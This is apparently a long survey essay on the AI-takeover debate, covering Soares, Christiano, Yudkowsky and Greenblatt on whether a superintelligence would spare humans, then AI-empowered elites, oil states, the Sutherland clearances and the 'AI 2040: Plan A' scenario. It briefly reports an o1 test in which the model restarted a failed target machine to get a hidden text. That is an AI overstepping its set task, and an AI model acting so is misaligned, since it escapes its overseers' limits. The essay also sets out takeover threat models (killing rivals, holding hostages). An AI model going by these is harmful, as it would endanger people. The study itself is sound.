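The argument over what a superintelligence would do with humans it had no use for has mostly taken place in a few essays and their comments. Nearly everyone involved agrees that such a system would give up very little by sparing humanity, but they disagree about whether that would save anyone.

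### Why an indifferent AI would not leave people alone

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans would still have reasons to kill them. He wrote it for people who accept that an AI might not care about them but expect it to leave them alone because it would have no reason to go out of its way to kill them.

One possible reason to destroy the biosphere is energy. An AI that burned plants and animals for fuel could do everything else it wanted slightly sooner. Speed would matter to an AI that wanted to use as much of the universe as possible, because cosmic expansion keeps carrying galaxies permanently out of reach. Soares recalls, with a warning that he hadn't checked the figure in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If that figure is right, the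 biosphere is a fairly poor energy source, equal to about ten days of sunlight and usable only once.

An AI that wanted more energy or matter might enclose the Sun in a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of collectors that catches nearly all its light, or take it apart for material. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and the physicist Seth Lloyd has calculated that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to the energy it contains, most of which is in its mass. If the Sun were enclosed or gone, the Earth would freeze and everyone on it would die, even if the AI never acted against them directly.

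People often reply that the AI could mine asteroids instead. Soares answers that it could do both, and that it would take the biosphere's energy if there was more of it than the AI needed to spend collecting it, however much it was already getting from the Sun. A farmer with a thousand acres of maize may drain the last marsh for the same reason, if the extra crop pays for the drainage.

Soares also gives a reason an AI might kill people that has little to do with resources. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch them all indefinitely or to protect everything the AI owns from whatever they built next. Habitat destruction is a poor guide to this motive, because people don't drain marshes out of fear of the animals living there. Wolves are a closer parallel, because farmers exterminated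 them across much of Europe for attacking livestock. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, replied that several superintelligent guards for each human would use few resources compared with feeding that human.

Soares thinks trading with the AI would protect humans only until the AI's engineering improved. People keep cows because nobody can yet turn a cow's atoms into something more useful than a cow. An AI that could turn a human's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that needed no payment, would have no reason to keep trading with the human.

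### Warming the Earth by using energy

In a reply to Soares's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he thinks rapid industrial growth would wreck the Earth's climate, and that this is a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. None of these writers calculates how much industry that would take, but it is easy to estimate roughly.

People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI's machines used a thousand times as much energy as people do today, and got it from a source other than sunlight, nearly all of it would end up as extra heat:

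20 TW × 1,000 = 20,000 TW

20,000 TW ÷ 122,000 TW ≈ 16%

A planet warms until it radiates as much heat as it receives, and the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like an object at about 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. With 16% more heat to lose, it would have to reach:

255 K × 1.16^(1/4) ≈ 265 K

That is about 10 °C of warming before feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the ground would probably warm far more. Climate modellers disagree about whether the oceans could last long under such heating.

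The calculation applies to energy from nuclear fission or fusion, and to power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. A thousandfold increase in energy use would take about 350 years at 2% growth a year, but only ten years if energy use doubled every year.

The heat would endanger even people far from any machine, so premise 2 doesn't explain this harm, just as it doesn't explain the polar bear's loss of sea ice.

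### A billionth of the universe

An AI could avoid overheating the Earth by building more slowly or by building elsewhere. Christiano's main complaint is that Soares doesn't estimate how much an AI would give up by doing this. He guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

Keeping the Earth liveable would set the AI back mainly by delaying it. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. *permanent disempowerment is the baseline* puts the number of galaxies within reach at about 4 billion. If the expansion of the universe carries one of them out of reach every few years, the AI would lose roughly a ten-billionth of the total in a year's delay, and about a twelfth of that in a month's. Both fractions fall within Christiano's range.

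Christiano argues that if sparing humans took only a trillionth of an AI's resources, the gain from taking people's resources would hardly matter, and even a tiny preference for or against humans would decide their fate. For humanity as a whole, a trillionth of the world's resources is about $100 a year. People spend more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano doubts that anyone can be confident that an AI would care less about its makers than people do about such things, since minds produced by a messy process seldom have simple goals.

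He doesn't find this very reassuring. He thinks an AI takeover has roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but mostly for reasons other than indifference:

- AIs fighting one another might need to grow fast or seize what humans have. A few days' lead makes almost no difference to the total that all of them end up with, but it could give one of them a much larger share.
- A fairly weak AI might kill many people while taking over, by carrying out threats or because it had no safer way to stop them resisting.
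- An AI might want something other than the most resources. It might want a data centre on the Earth in particular, be too impatient to wait a month, or dislike humans.

Christiano thinks an AI could also kill everyone out of pure indifference, but he considers this less likely than any of the other three.

His point about rival AIs matches the ecological record well. Several AIs, each willing to devote a billionth of its resources to humans, could still destroy humanity if none could trust the others to slow down. Hunters can wipe out ducks in the same way, even when they would all like to have ducks next year.

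Soares conceded that an AI was moderately likely to care a little about "something kinda like humans", and he didn't rule out a small future for humanity on a spare asteroid. But he expected such an AI to build an improved copy of humanity, which he counts as killing the original. He also expected one AI to win quickly, without a long fight over resources. Shulman objected that if people will probably survive, it is misleading to tell them that they will die, because most of them care more about their families than about distant galaxies.

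### The price of a hole in the shell

Yudkowsky returned to the question in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), answering people who want faster AI development and argue that an AI would have no need for the Earth because the solar system is so big. The Earth catches just under half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI could keep it lit by leaving a small hole in its Dyson sphere. The same share of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods businessman, would be $77.

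This fraction is within Christiano's range, although Yudkowsky is counting one star and Christiano is counting everything an AI might reach. Yudkowsky also agrees that it could be lower. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all 8 billion people need only 800 gigawatts, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Growing their food takes much more, because crops turn only a small part of sunlight into calories. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault could easily afford a $77 biscuit but would buy it only if he wanted it. An AI that cared about people could keep them alive even in a small solar system, but one that didn't would have no reason to let that sunlight through, however much energy it had.

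Yudkowsky also explains why humans couldn't get the sunlight they need through trade. According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. But the law assumes that both countries will survive and keep their land. European settlers could often gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them. Human labour may be worth less than the sunlight that keeps humans alive, just as a horse's work may be worth less than its hay.

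The essay assumes that some superintelligence would try to take all the sunlight. Yudkowsky's simplest argument is that a company whose AI sought only a few gigawatts would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also describes a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The target computer had failed to start, so the model found a way to restart it with an instruction to print the text. This shows how persistent training can make a model at an assigned task, but it isn't much evidence that a model would try to take a star's entire output. The argument about companies is better, because many AIs with modest aims would not protect us from one that tried to take all the sunlight.

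Readers on LessWrong pointed out that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, which would be about 0.06% of his wealth. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Arnault doesn't give to whoever asks. Another reader thought the comparison unfair because humans would only be asking to keep something they already have, which most people grant more readily than a gift. But the animals in this history also stood to lose something they already had, as the snail darter did when Congress voted to flood its river.

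### Estimates of the deaths

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated the death toll in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumes that AIs working against their developers' intentions have seized practically all power. On average, he expects about half of the people alive to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He built these figures from three causes:

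| Cause of death | Expected effect | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead, or changed so much that it amounts to death | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Kills about a quarter of people on average | 5% |

Industrial expansion, the counterpart of habitat loss, accounts for more than half of the risk of human extinction. Greenblatt thinks it would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent that. But he thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive, either because they care a little themselves or because they expect someone else, such as an alien civilisation, to reward them for keeping people alive.

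He allows a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be impatient or in a race with one another. They might also never get round to acting on it, and he notes that human organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities that take few resources and are unconnected with their other work. That leaves about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. He adds a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, for which the AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources, and this would save people in some of the remaining cases.

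Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. They depend heavily on the estimate of an 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little about humans. One reader who accepted the general argument put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%, mostly because of the hope of a future trade with aliens. At that figure, extinction would be the most likely result. Nobody has direct evidence about which estimate is closer.

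Humans might also survive but lose the Earth. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the planet would probably take less than a billionth of the AIs' resources, and that keeping people alive in a shelter while the oceans boiled would take even less. Scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers would take the least, perhaps a trillionth. An AI with very little concern for people would presumably choose the shelter or the scans. Conservationists did something similar when they moved every remaining condor into cages, although they meant to release the birds.

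### Whether a little concern buys a little land

Another reader questioned Greenblatt's inference that an AI that cares slightly about something would give it a small share of its resources. The reader argued that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. By the same reasoning, if preserving the Earth meant giving up one galaxy, an AI that slightly values the Earth would still take the galaxy, because a hundred billion stars are worth more to it, even though they are a tiny fraction of the total.

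Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources. He thinks this attitude is natural for a mind, because even fairly calculating people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. The reader agreed that people often behave this way but doubted that AIs trained by trial and error would.

The Atlanta shoppers, whose offers hardly changed with the number of birds, suggest that people may give to a good cause without working out what else the money could do. An AI that compared every use of its resources might lack this habit. If so, it would give up a galaxy for humans only if it valued them more than whatever it could make with that galaxy, however small a share of its resources that was.

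The share of income that people spend on wildlife gives a rough standard of comparison. *Financing Nature*, a 2020 report by the Paulson Institute, The Nature Conservancy and a Cornell University research centre, estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on conserving biodiversity in 2019. World output was about $87 trillion, so the share was around 0.15%. Nobody in the debate sets that against Christiano's figures, but the comparison is simple if we round world output to $100 trillion:

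| | Share of resources | In dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human spending on conservation | 0.15% | $150 billion |
| Christiano's high estimate for sparing humans | One billionth | $100,000 |
| Christiano's low estimate for sparing humans | One trillionth | $100 |

The share of their resources that people spend on wildlife is between 1.5 million and 1.5 billion times the share an AI would need to spend on people. So an AI could spare people even if it were only a millionth as generous to them as they are to wildlife.

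People divide this money unevenly, though. The average conservation project in Guénard and colleagues' study received about $130,000, or roughly a billionth of one year's world output, yet most threatened species got nothing. People can spend more than a thousandth of their income on wildlife without spending even a billionth on a particular frog. By Greenblatt's standard, humanity has a strong motive to protect wildlife, but species still die out.

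Humans would have two advantages over the frog. First, an AI would certainly know that they existed, whereas people lose many species without noticing. Second, if Christiano is right, sparing humans would take few resources, whereas saving all threatened wildlife would be expensive. *Financing Nature* estimated that adequate protection would cost five to eight times what the world was spending. Some species are disappearing because people care about them but not enough to pay for their protection, and that would be much less of a problem for humans if sparing them took so little.

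### An AI that conserved people

*Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page Yudkowsky and Soares published online in 2025 to accompany their book, responds to the hope that an AI would protect humans as conservationists protect wildlife. They mainly object that an AI would probably never develop such a wish, which they regard as a quirk of human minds. They also argue that humans might not do well even if it did.

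The argument is that people mainly want to preserve the parts of nature they find beautiful, interesting or valuable, rather than nature as such. Pandas have many defenders, but the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog had few, and both are extinct. Some people would gladly exterminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. An AI's wish to preserve things would be mixed up with its other preferences in the same way, and nobody knows whether humans would be among the things it wanted to preserve.

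Conservationists with unlimited power might also change what they saved. Screwworm fly larvae eat living animals from the inside. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people who could redesign the fly would leave it unchanged when they could at least give its victims an anaesthetic. An AI might find some human states of mind just as repellent, and produce a new breed of people who never felt lonely or who had no music.

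The ecological record supports the point about selection much better than the point about remaking. People who look after wild animals do interfere with them, for example by darting mustangs with contraceptives and treating wounded gorillas. But most conservationists want wild animals to stay wild, and many would object to a redesigned gorilla. That may only be because nobody can make one yet. People have greatly changed farm animals through breeding alone.

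A commenter on Soares's post suggests that AIs that learn from human culture might acquire a habit of respecting the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI would not want to create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing ones alone. This would protect humans better than a fondness for them, because it wouldn't depend on their being interesting. It is still unclear whether training produces such a habit, and whether the habit would last as the AI became more powerful.

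An AI might also value people for their historical importance. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could satisfy that interest with preserved brains, or with a file recording how everyone's atoms were arranged. Museums have similarly kept preserved specimens of the Rocky Mountain locust for over a century. In the most plausible story Yudkowsky and Soares know of in which humanity goes on living, aliens buy a copy of the record and run digital humans in something like a zoo.

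### Alive without a say

*permanent disempowerment is the baseline* is more optimistic about humans being useless to an AI, since an AI that wanted nothing from people would have no reason to farm them. The post adds that matter and energy would be scarce even for a superintelligence, but skill and good design would take it almost no effort, so it could make a small allotment extremely pleasant. The people living there would still never have enough matter to grow into anything that could rival the AI.

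A reader of the post called this outcome fragile, because an AI that valued humanity slightly less would let people die out, and one that valued humanity slightly more would give people a real share of power. The range is probably wider than that. People care about mountain gorillas enough to pay for guards and vets, but nobody has proposed giving the gorillas a vote or returning most of their forest. On Christiano's figures, humans would end up in something like the gorillas' position if an AI were anywhere from a billionth to perhaps a hundredth as generous to them as to itself.

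In the discussion, the post's author conceded a more worrying possibility, that a very stingy superintelligence might not keep anyone alive. It could store human DNA and a copy of the internet, then restart humanity later, when that was more convenient, with AIs playing the part of the first society. Humanity would then have a future, but everyone alive today would be dead. Existence value, taken this literally, could be satisfied by preserving the species, as a seed bank does, without protecting any particular person.

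Philosophers disagree about whether a comfortable allotment counts as a catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish extinction and near-extinction from two kinds of dependence. People have lost *control* if AI systems govern them but leave them a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, and have lost *autonomy* if AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. The paper counts a loss of autonomy as a failure to survive, but not a loss of control alone. By that standard, the allotment in *permanent disempowerment is the baseline* would count as survival if people there could still run their own lives. The gorillas are in a similar position, since they don't govern their forest but on most days decide where to eat and sleep.

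### When people would be worth farming

The two precedents forecast quite different lives, and the allotment is a third possibility:

| | Habitat loss | Allotment | Farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI wants | The sunlight, matter or energy people depend on | For people to exist, at a low price | Something it can get only from people |
| How many people live | Few or none | As many as the allotment supports | As many as production requires |
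| How they live | Badly, and probably not for long | Possibly very well | As cheaply as production allows |
| What would change it | Concern for people, or a cheaper source of the same resources | A loss of interest, or a better use for the space | A cheaper substitute for people |

Someone who wants humanity to survive at any cost should fear habitat loss most, but those who care more about how people live may reasonably fear farming more, since it could affect very large numbers of people for generations. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay complained that people who expect AIs to keep humans alive rarely mention outcomes worse than death. An AI that cares about people only a little, or in a distorted way, isn't obviously safer for them than one that doesn't care at all.

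Farming becomes the better guide if an AI has a use for people. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values a strange kind of symmetry found only in humans. It still wouldn't want today's humans to live freely. It would clone the most symmetrical person it could find, or breed even more symmetrical ones, and store them using as few resources as possible. Egg producers similarly bred hens to lay faster and kept them in terrible conditions, because that was the cheapest way to get eggs.

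The most obvious use for humans is labour. An AI that had just taken over might need people to run power stations and repair machines until it had enough robots. Greenblatt notes that it might also want human allies for a while. During this period people, unlike hens, would have some bargaining power because they could refuse to work. But they would lose it once the shortage of robots ended. American horses were worth feeding until the tractor came, and their numbers then fell by almost nine-tenths. An AI might well keep people for their labour at first, as farmers keep animals, and later destroy their habitat out of indifference, as humans have done to marsh birds.

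People could remain useful for longer as a source of data. An AI might want human conversation, judgements or approval because its training had rewarded it for getting them. It would then have the same reasons as the symmetry-loving AI to produce them with few resources. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85% expected that an AI that had learned a distorted concern for humans would be more likely to run crude simulations of people who praised it all day. Simulated people would replace real ones, as cultured meat might replace cattle, and whether that was an improvement would depend on whether the simulations could suffer.

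Hostages are different because they produce nothing and have value only through somebody else's concern for them. An AI in conflict with human governments, or with another AI that cared about people, might hold a population to extract concessions. It would have a reason to keep them alive but none to treat them well, and it might hurt some of them to make its threats believable. Greenblatt thinks such threats are unlikely but could lead to outcomes worse than death. Friends with some power over the captor would normally be an advantage, as they were for the mustangs, but they are also the reason a hostage is held.

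## An AI-empowered elite with no use for most people

If an AI did exactly what its owners told it, everyone else's future would depend on what those owners wanted. The owners could be a government, the heads of a company or a single family. If their machines did all the work and the fighting, the owners might have little need for other people, just as farmers had little need for horses once they had tractors.

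Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related one. Both hold that governments and companies look after ordinary people largely because they need them, but they differ over who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine expect the humans who control AI to take most of the wealth, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that power could pass gradually to AI systems without anyone seizing it, until even presidents and company directors had little say.

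### What rulers have needed people for

According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations care about people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that taxes wages collects more when workers are healthy and well educated, so it has a reason to pay for schools and roads. Kulveit and colleagues look at the state in more detail, and describe roughly four needs:

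| What rulers need | How the need protects people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Productive workers bring in more revenue | Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders, or let the government fall | Machines could do the watching and fighting |
| Officials and judges | They use their own judgement when they apply the rules | AI could draft, interpret and enforce the rules |
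| Consent | Laws work because most people obey without force, and a revolt is always possible | AI could predict unrest and stop it early |

The need for soldiers may be the most important limit on how much harm a government can do to its people. If it harms the people its soldiers come from too much, the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Even dictators have needed thousands of people willing to guard prisons and fire on crowds, but an army of drones would remove that need.

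The protection that voting gives people partly depends on the same needs. Kulveit and colleagues cite the American scholar Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their subjects because they relied on them for money and military service. A government that needed neither would lose much less by ignoring an election. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might well continue but have less and less effect on what the government did.

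An obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the state for money, reversing the present situation. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed its AI companies to fund this might fall behind rivals that didn't. People would still be better off with the income, but how secure it was would depend on how much influence they had over the government.

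The elite scenario also requires AI that can replace nearly everyone and still obeys its owners. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If robots lagged well behind software, electricians and dockers could still cut off the elite's income by striking. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *The Intelligence Curse* made the opposite objection, that the story seems to assume progress will stop after AI can do every job but before it becomes dangerous. If progress continued, the elite might lose control and face a superintelligence along with everyone else.

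### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money without needing a productive population. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, because they live on the rent from a resource, usually oil. Drago and Laine think AI will give rulers similar but stronger incentives, since oil runs out and a country still needs people to pump and guard it.

Their starkest example is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But the Congo has also been through long wars, and minerals bring in no money for schools until they are mined. The LessWrong commenter objected that the Congo and Norway, the usual success story, differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

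Drago and Laine take a better comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat then ruled each for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource rents. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the oil money.

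Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt. Rulers who face a credible threat buy off the population with schools and clinics, and Oman's sultan had come to power in 1970 in the middle of a rebellion. The Omani government therefore had a reason to spend money on keeping people content, even though it didn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that this reason would survive advanced AI, because a government with good enough surveillance and drones could detect and defeat nearly any revolt.

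Norway did well without a threat of that kind. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a fund, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. In 2010, raw materials made up 62% of Norway's exports and 50% of Russia's (Carnegie Endowment, 2017), so heavy reliance on resources doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

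This is encouraging for people who live in democracies, but it isn't a full test. Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources, and it needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army. No government has ever been able to do without its people entirely. The oil states only show what happens when a government depends less on its people for revenue, and the results have ranged from democracy in Norway to dictatorship in Equatorial Guinea.

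### Being ignored and being moved

Most of the harm in these oil states comes from neglect. Equatorial Guinea's oil is offshore, so the president's circle can sell it without disturbing anyone's farmland. People ignored by their government can still grow food and trade with one another, as most humans did for most of history. They would be poor and many would die young, but they could survive without being useful to the elite.

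They could not do this if the elite also wanted their land, water or power supply. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people might lose these without anyone giving an order. AI-run businesses could make more money from a hectare or a megawatt than people could, and would outbid them for it. The price of food and housing would rise until many people couldn't afford them, even while the economy grew very fast. City dwellers would be in trouble first, since few own farmland.

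This is the human version of habitat loss, and it fits premise 2 closely. Kulveit and colleagues also compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they don't understand. The comparison doesn't suit people who are being outbid, because farmers keep their cattle fed.

People would need different protection against neglect than against displacement. An income would help people whom the elite merely ignored, since they could spend it on what their neighbours produced. If the elite displaced them, a fixed income would buy less every year as the price of land and energy rose, so a secure right to land and energy would protect them better.

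### The Sutherland clearances

During the Highland Clearances, between about 1760 and 1860, landowners in the Scottish Highlands moved or evicted a large part of the rural population. Some of the largest removals took place between 1807 and 1821 on the estate of Elizabeth, Countess of Sutherland, who owned more than half of a county in the far north. The historians who study the clearances were not writing about AI, so the comparison with an AI-empowered elite is an inference from their work.

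Highland landowners once needed many tenants. Clan chiefs gave out land in return for military service, and landowners still raised regiments for the army after the British state broke the clans' military power in 1746. They also needed workers to burn kelp, a seaweed, to make alkali for soap and glass. In a short survey of the clearances for history teachers, the historian Tom Devine (1987) estimates that 25,000 to 30,000 people worked in this trade by 1815. To stop tenants leaving, landowners pushed for a law in 1803 that raised the fare to North America from about £3.50 to more than £10, according to *Cruelty, Grievance, Denial* (Dublin Review of Books, 2007).

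In 1799 the Countess wrote of her tenants that men who refused to join her regiment no longer had "any advantage over sheep or any useful animal", according to a London Review of Books review of a book by the historian James Hunter.

Sheep farmers could soon pay two to three times as much rent as the existing tenants, according to the same review. On the nearby Strathy estate, one sheep farmer who paid £400 replaced eighteen families who had paid £185 between them. Contemporaries thought one shepherd could manage 600 sheep. Devine puts the number of sheep in Sutherland at 130,000 by about 1820, and at that ratio they would have needed only about 220 shepherds.

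Devine explains that large flocks of sheep could not get through the winter on the hills alone. They needed low, sheltered ground, and the villages stood on that ground because it was the only land fit for crops. The tenants could not share the glen with the sheep, just as the Rocky Mountain locust could not share its valleys with ploughed fields.

The estate removed about 300 people for its first big sheep farm in 1807. It removed some 430 families in 1814, another 425 in 1819 and 522 in 1820. Devine estimates that between 8,000 and 9,000 people moved to the coast in all. According to some accounts, the Countess evicted 15,000 people, but the London Review of Books gives 15,000 as the number living on the Sutherlands' land. The family had believed that 3,000 people lived there.

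### What the tenants got in exchange

The estate had a plan for the people it moved. It offered them *crofts*, smallholdings on the coast, and made these too small to live on so that tenants would have to take up fishing or wage work. It built fishing villages and opened a coal mine. In some years it also bought tenants' cattle at good prices or cancelled their unpaid rent. Even according to an older and very hostile account on Electric Scotland, a history website, the 90 families moved in 1807 got new plots 15 to 17 miles away and could bring their cattle, though they had to leave their crops unprotected.

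Later removals were harsher. Tenants had previously taken their roof beams with them to build new houses, because timber was scarce. An account from the period on the National Library of Scotland's *1814-20* page describes the evictors burning the houses instead of letting them do this, while the able-bodied men were away with the cattle. Margaret MacKay, a bedridden old woman, died six days after her daughter dragged her out of a burning house. A court tried the estate's manager, Patrick Sellar, for culpable homicide in 1816 and acquitted him. The judge had been a partner in a law firm that did much work for the estate.

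A minister wrote to the estate in 1818 on behalf of 220 families, arguing that people from inland could not make a living on the coast. The estate's own staff reported that few of the new crofts were good enough. James Loch, who was in overall charge, went ahead with the move to the coast anyway. He seems to have believed that it would benefit the tenants, but they had no way to make him wait until he had checked whether it would.

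Most of the people evicted stayed in the area at first. By the estate's own count, 68% of the tenants it evicted in 1819 became tenants elsewhere on its land and only 2% emigrated. Houston (1986), who studied the south-east of the county, called the supposed link between removal and emigration "varied and nebulous".

Historians disagree mainly about how much to blame the landowners. Hunter, in *Set Adrift upon the World*, calls the Sutherland clearances "deliberate depopulation". Devine calls them a remarkable programme of social engineering, which kept people on the estate for a while before their numbers fell. Eric Richards sees the clearances as part of changes in farming across Europe, and thinks even kind landowners faced hard choices on such poor land. But according to the Dublin Review of Books, he also thinks the evidence broadly supports the popular story, in which landowners acted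 with little restraint. Some websites call the clearances genocide, an accusation Richards mentions only in passing.

On any of these readings, the Sutherland tenants were still of some use to their landlord, who wanted their labour for fishing as well as their land for sheep. Elsewhere in the Highlands, and especially in the west, landowners later had tenants they had no use for at all. The kelp trade collapsed after 1815, the potato crop failed from 1846, and landowners feared that they would have to feed everyone. They had recently tried to make emigration too expensive, but many now stopped resettling tenants and offered them a choice between eviction and a paid passage overseas. About 16,000 people left with help from landlords or charities between 1846 and 1856.

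### A plan that leaves 99% of the world alone

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a much more generous division of land. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, says the scenario is a recommendation and not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the plan is meant as a minimum standard, so that people can ask whether a rival proposal would lead to an outcome at least as good.

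There is no selfish elite in Plan A. Everyone receives a Citizen's Dividend, and a footnote that one reader quotes has the average person's real wealth rising about 200-fold during the 2030s. But robots do most of the work, so the plan still has to say where people will live. By 2036 it divides the world into three kinds of territory:

- **Industrial special economic zones** have gigantic mines and city-sized factories full of robots, and no humans.
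- **Arcologies** are dense new settlements, each something like a skyscraper joined to a shopping mall, with nature all around.
- **Historic and nature preserves** cover everything else, or 99% of the world. Yosemite, Paris and New York look much as they did in 2025, with more tourists.

In *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a reader who otherwise takes the scenario seriously questions how the world would get there. Only about 18% of the world is in nature reserves of any kind today, and governments are struggling to reach 30% by 2030. The critic can think of two explanations. People might drift away to the arcologies because they had nothing left to do at home, or somebody might negotiate their removal.

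If people drifted away, someone would have to look after what they left behind, since roofs fall in and paths disappear. The critic asks who would pay for that, and doubts that AI could easily take over, because much of what it takes to maintain such places is known only to the people who live there. If somebody negotiated the removal, the question would be who decided which neighbourhood became a warehouse. In the scenario, one character's relative gets a huge sum for land in an industrial zone, but the critic asks what would happen to owners who refuse to sell. Leaving the decision to the market would probably preserve the places where rich people live.

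The critic also asks what the preserves are for, and suggests tourism, clean air, existence value or keeping options open. The answer would affect how well people could live there. A preserve for tourists needs hotels and roads, while one for wildlife might have no room for residents, as the Batwa found. In Plan A the preserves include whole cities, so most people might never have to move, but the passage doesn't say whether they could keep changing the places where they live.

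One commenter replied that land wouldn't be scarce because AI would need at most 1% of the planet's surface, and probably between 0.0001% and 0.1%, at least until it was powerful enough to overrule humans. The commenter gave no calculation for either figure. The commenter also thought that more AI could do the maintenance.

Even if the 1% figure is right, the location of that 1% matters a great deal. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so 1% is about 5 million, or roughly half the area of the United States. By most estimates, all the world's towns and cities cover less than that. Factories and data centres do best on flat ground with water, ports and power lines, which is also where people have built their homes. The sheep farmers of Sutherland had plenty of empty mountain land but still needed the valley floor.

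Another reader pointed out that zoning rules already turn many inhabited places into something like preserves. The critic answered that the plan relies on strong property rights to protect people, yet puts its arcologies where planning law can't stop them. Sutherland's tenants would have been much safer under Plan A, since they would have had a dividend and might have had a say. Plan A's promises would be less reliable if the people who ran the factories could change them later without anyone else's agreement.

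### How a human elite differs from an indifferent AI

A human elite might support people it no longer needed, which an AI with no concern for humans would never do. The elite would have relatives and old friends among those people, and would share many of their moral beliefs. Such ties and beliefs did some good in the Highlands during the potato famine, when some landowners spent heavily to feed tenants who could pay them nothing, and a few went bankrupt.

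But kinship with their tenants didn't stop the chiefs from becoming ordinary landlords. Many tenants believed their families' service had earned them a right to clan land. Chiefs gradually stopped honouring that belief, and by the end of the 1850s more than two-thirds of Highland estates had been sold, often to outsiders who had never shared it. Similarly, the founders of an AI company might feel a duty to the public that their grandchildren don't feel.

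People today also start with far more legal protection. Most small tenants in the Highlands had no lease, and a landlord could evict them with a writ from the local sheriff's court. Parliament did not give crofters secure possession of their land until 1886, soon after many of them got the vote. By then most of the inland valleys were empty. Modern citizens already have property and votes. Norway's experience with oil suggests that people should secure their share while governments still need them.

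A rich elite could afford to support everyone else. If output grew 200-fold, as in Plan A, half a percent of it would be enough to pay today's average income to every person in a population of today's size. That share is small, though larger than what an AI might have to give up to spare humanity. But Equatorial Guinea shows that rulers who can afford to support their people don't always do so.

Human rulers can also fear the people they rule, while an indifferent AI might not. Fear seems to have helped the people of Oman, but it can also lead to repression. In 1792 tenants in Ross-shire, just south of Sutherland, drove thousands of sheep off the land in protest, and officials worried by the French Revolution sent soldiers. An elite that was sure of its machines would have little reason to buy people off, but a less confident one might decide that idle people were too dangerous to leave alone.

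The Sutherland managers also despised the tenants. Sellar called them "barbarous hordes", and his partner called them "a set of savages", although they would walk for three hours to church. This contempt may have made it easier for the managers to ignore objections that they would have listened to from people like themselves. People often seem to need a low opinion of other people before they burn down their houses, whereas road builders can destroy an anthill without thinking badly of ants.

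Some rulers also enjoy having people beneath them. An elite with no economic need for servants might still want admirers, or somebody to humiliate. Those people would have a use, so their position would be closer to that of farmed animals than marsh birds.
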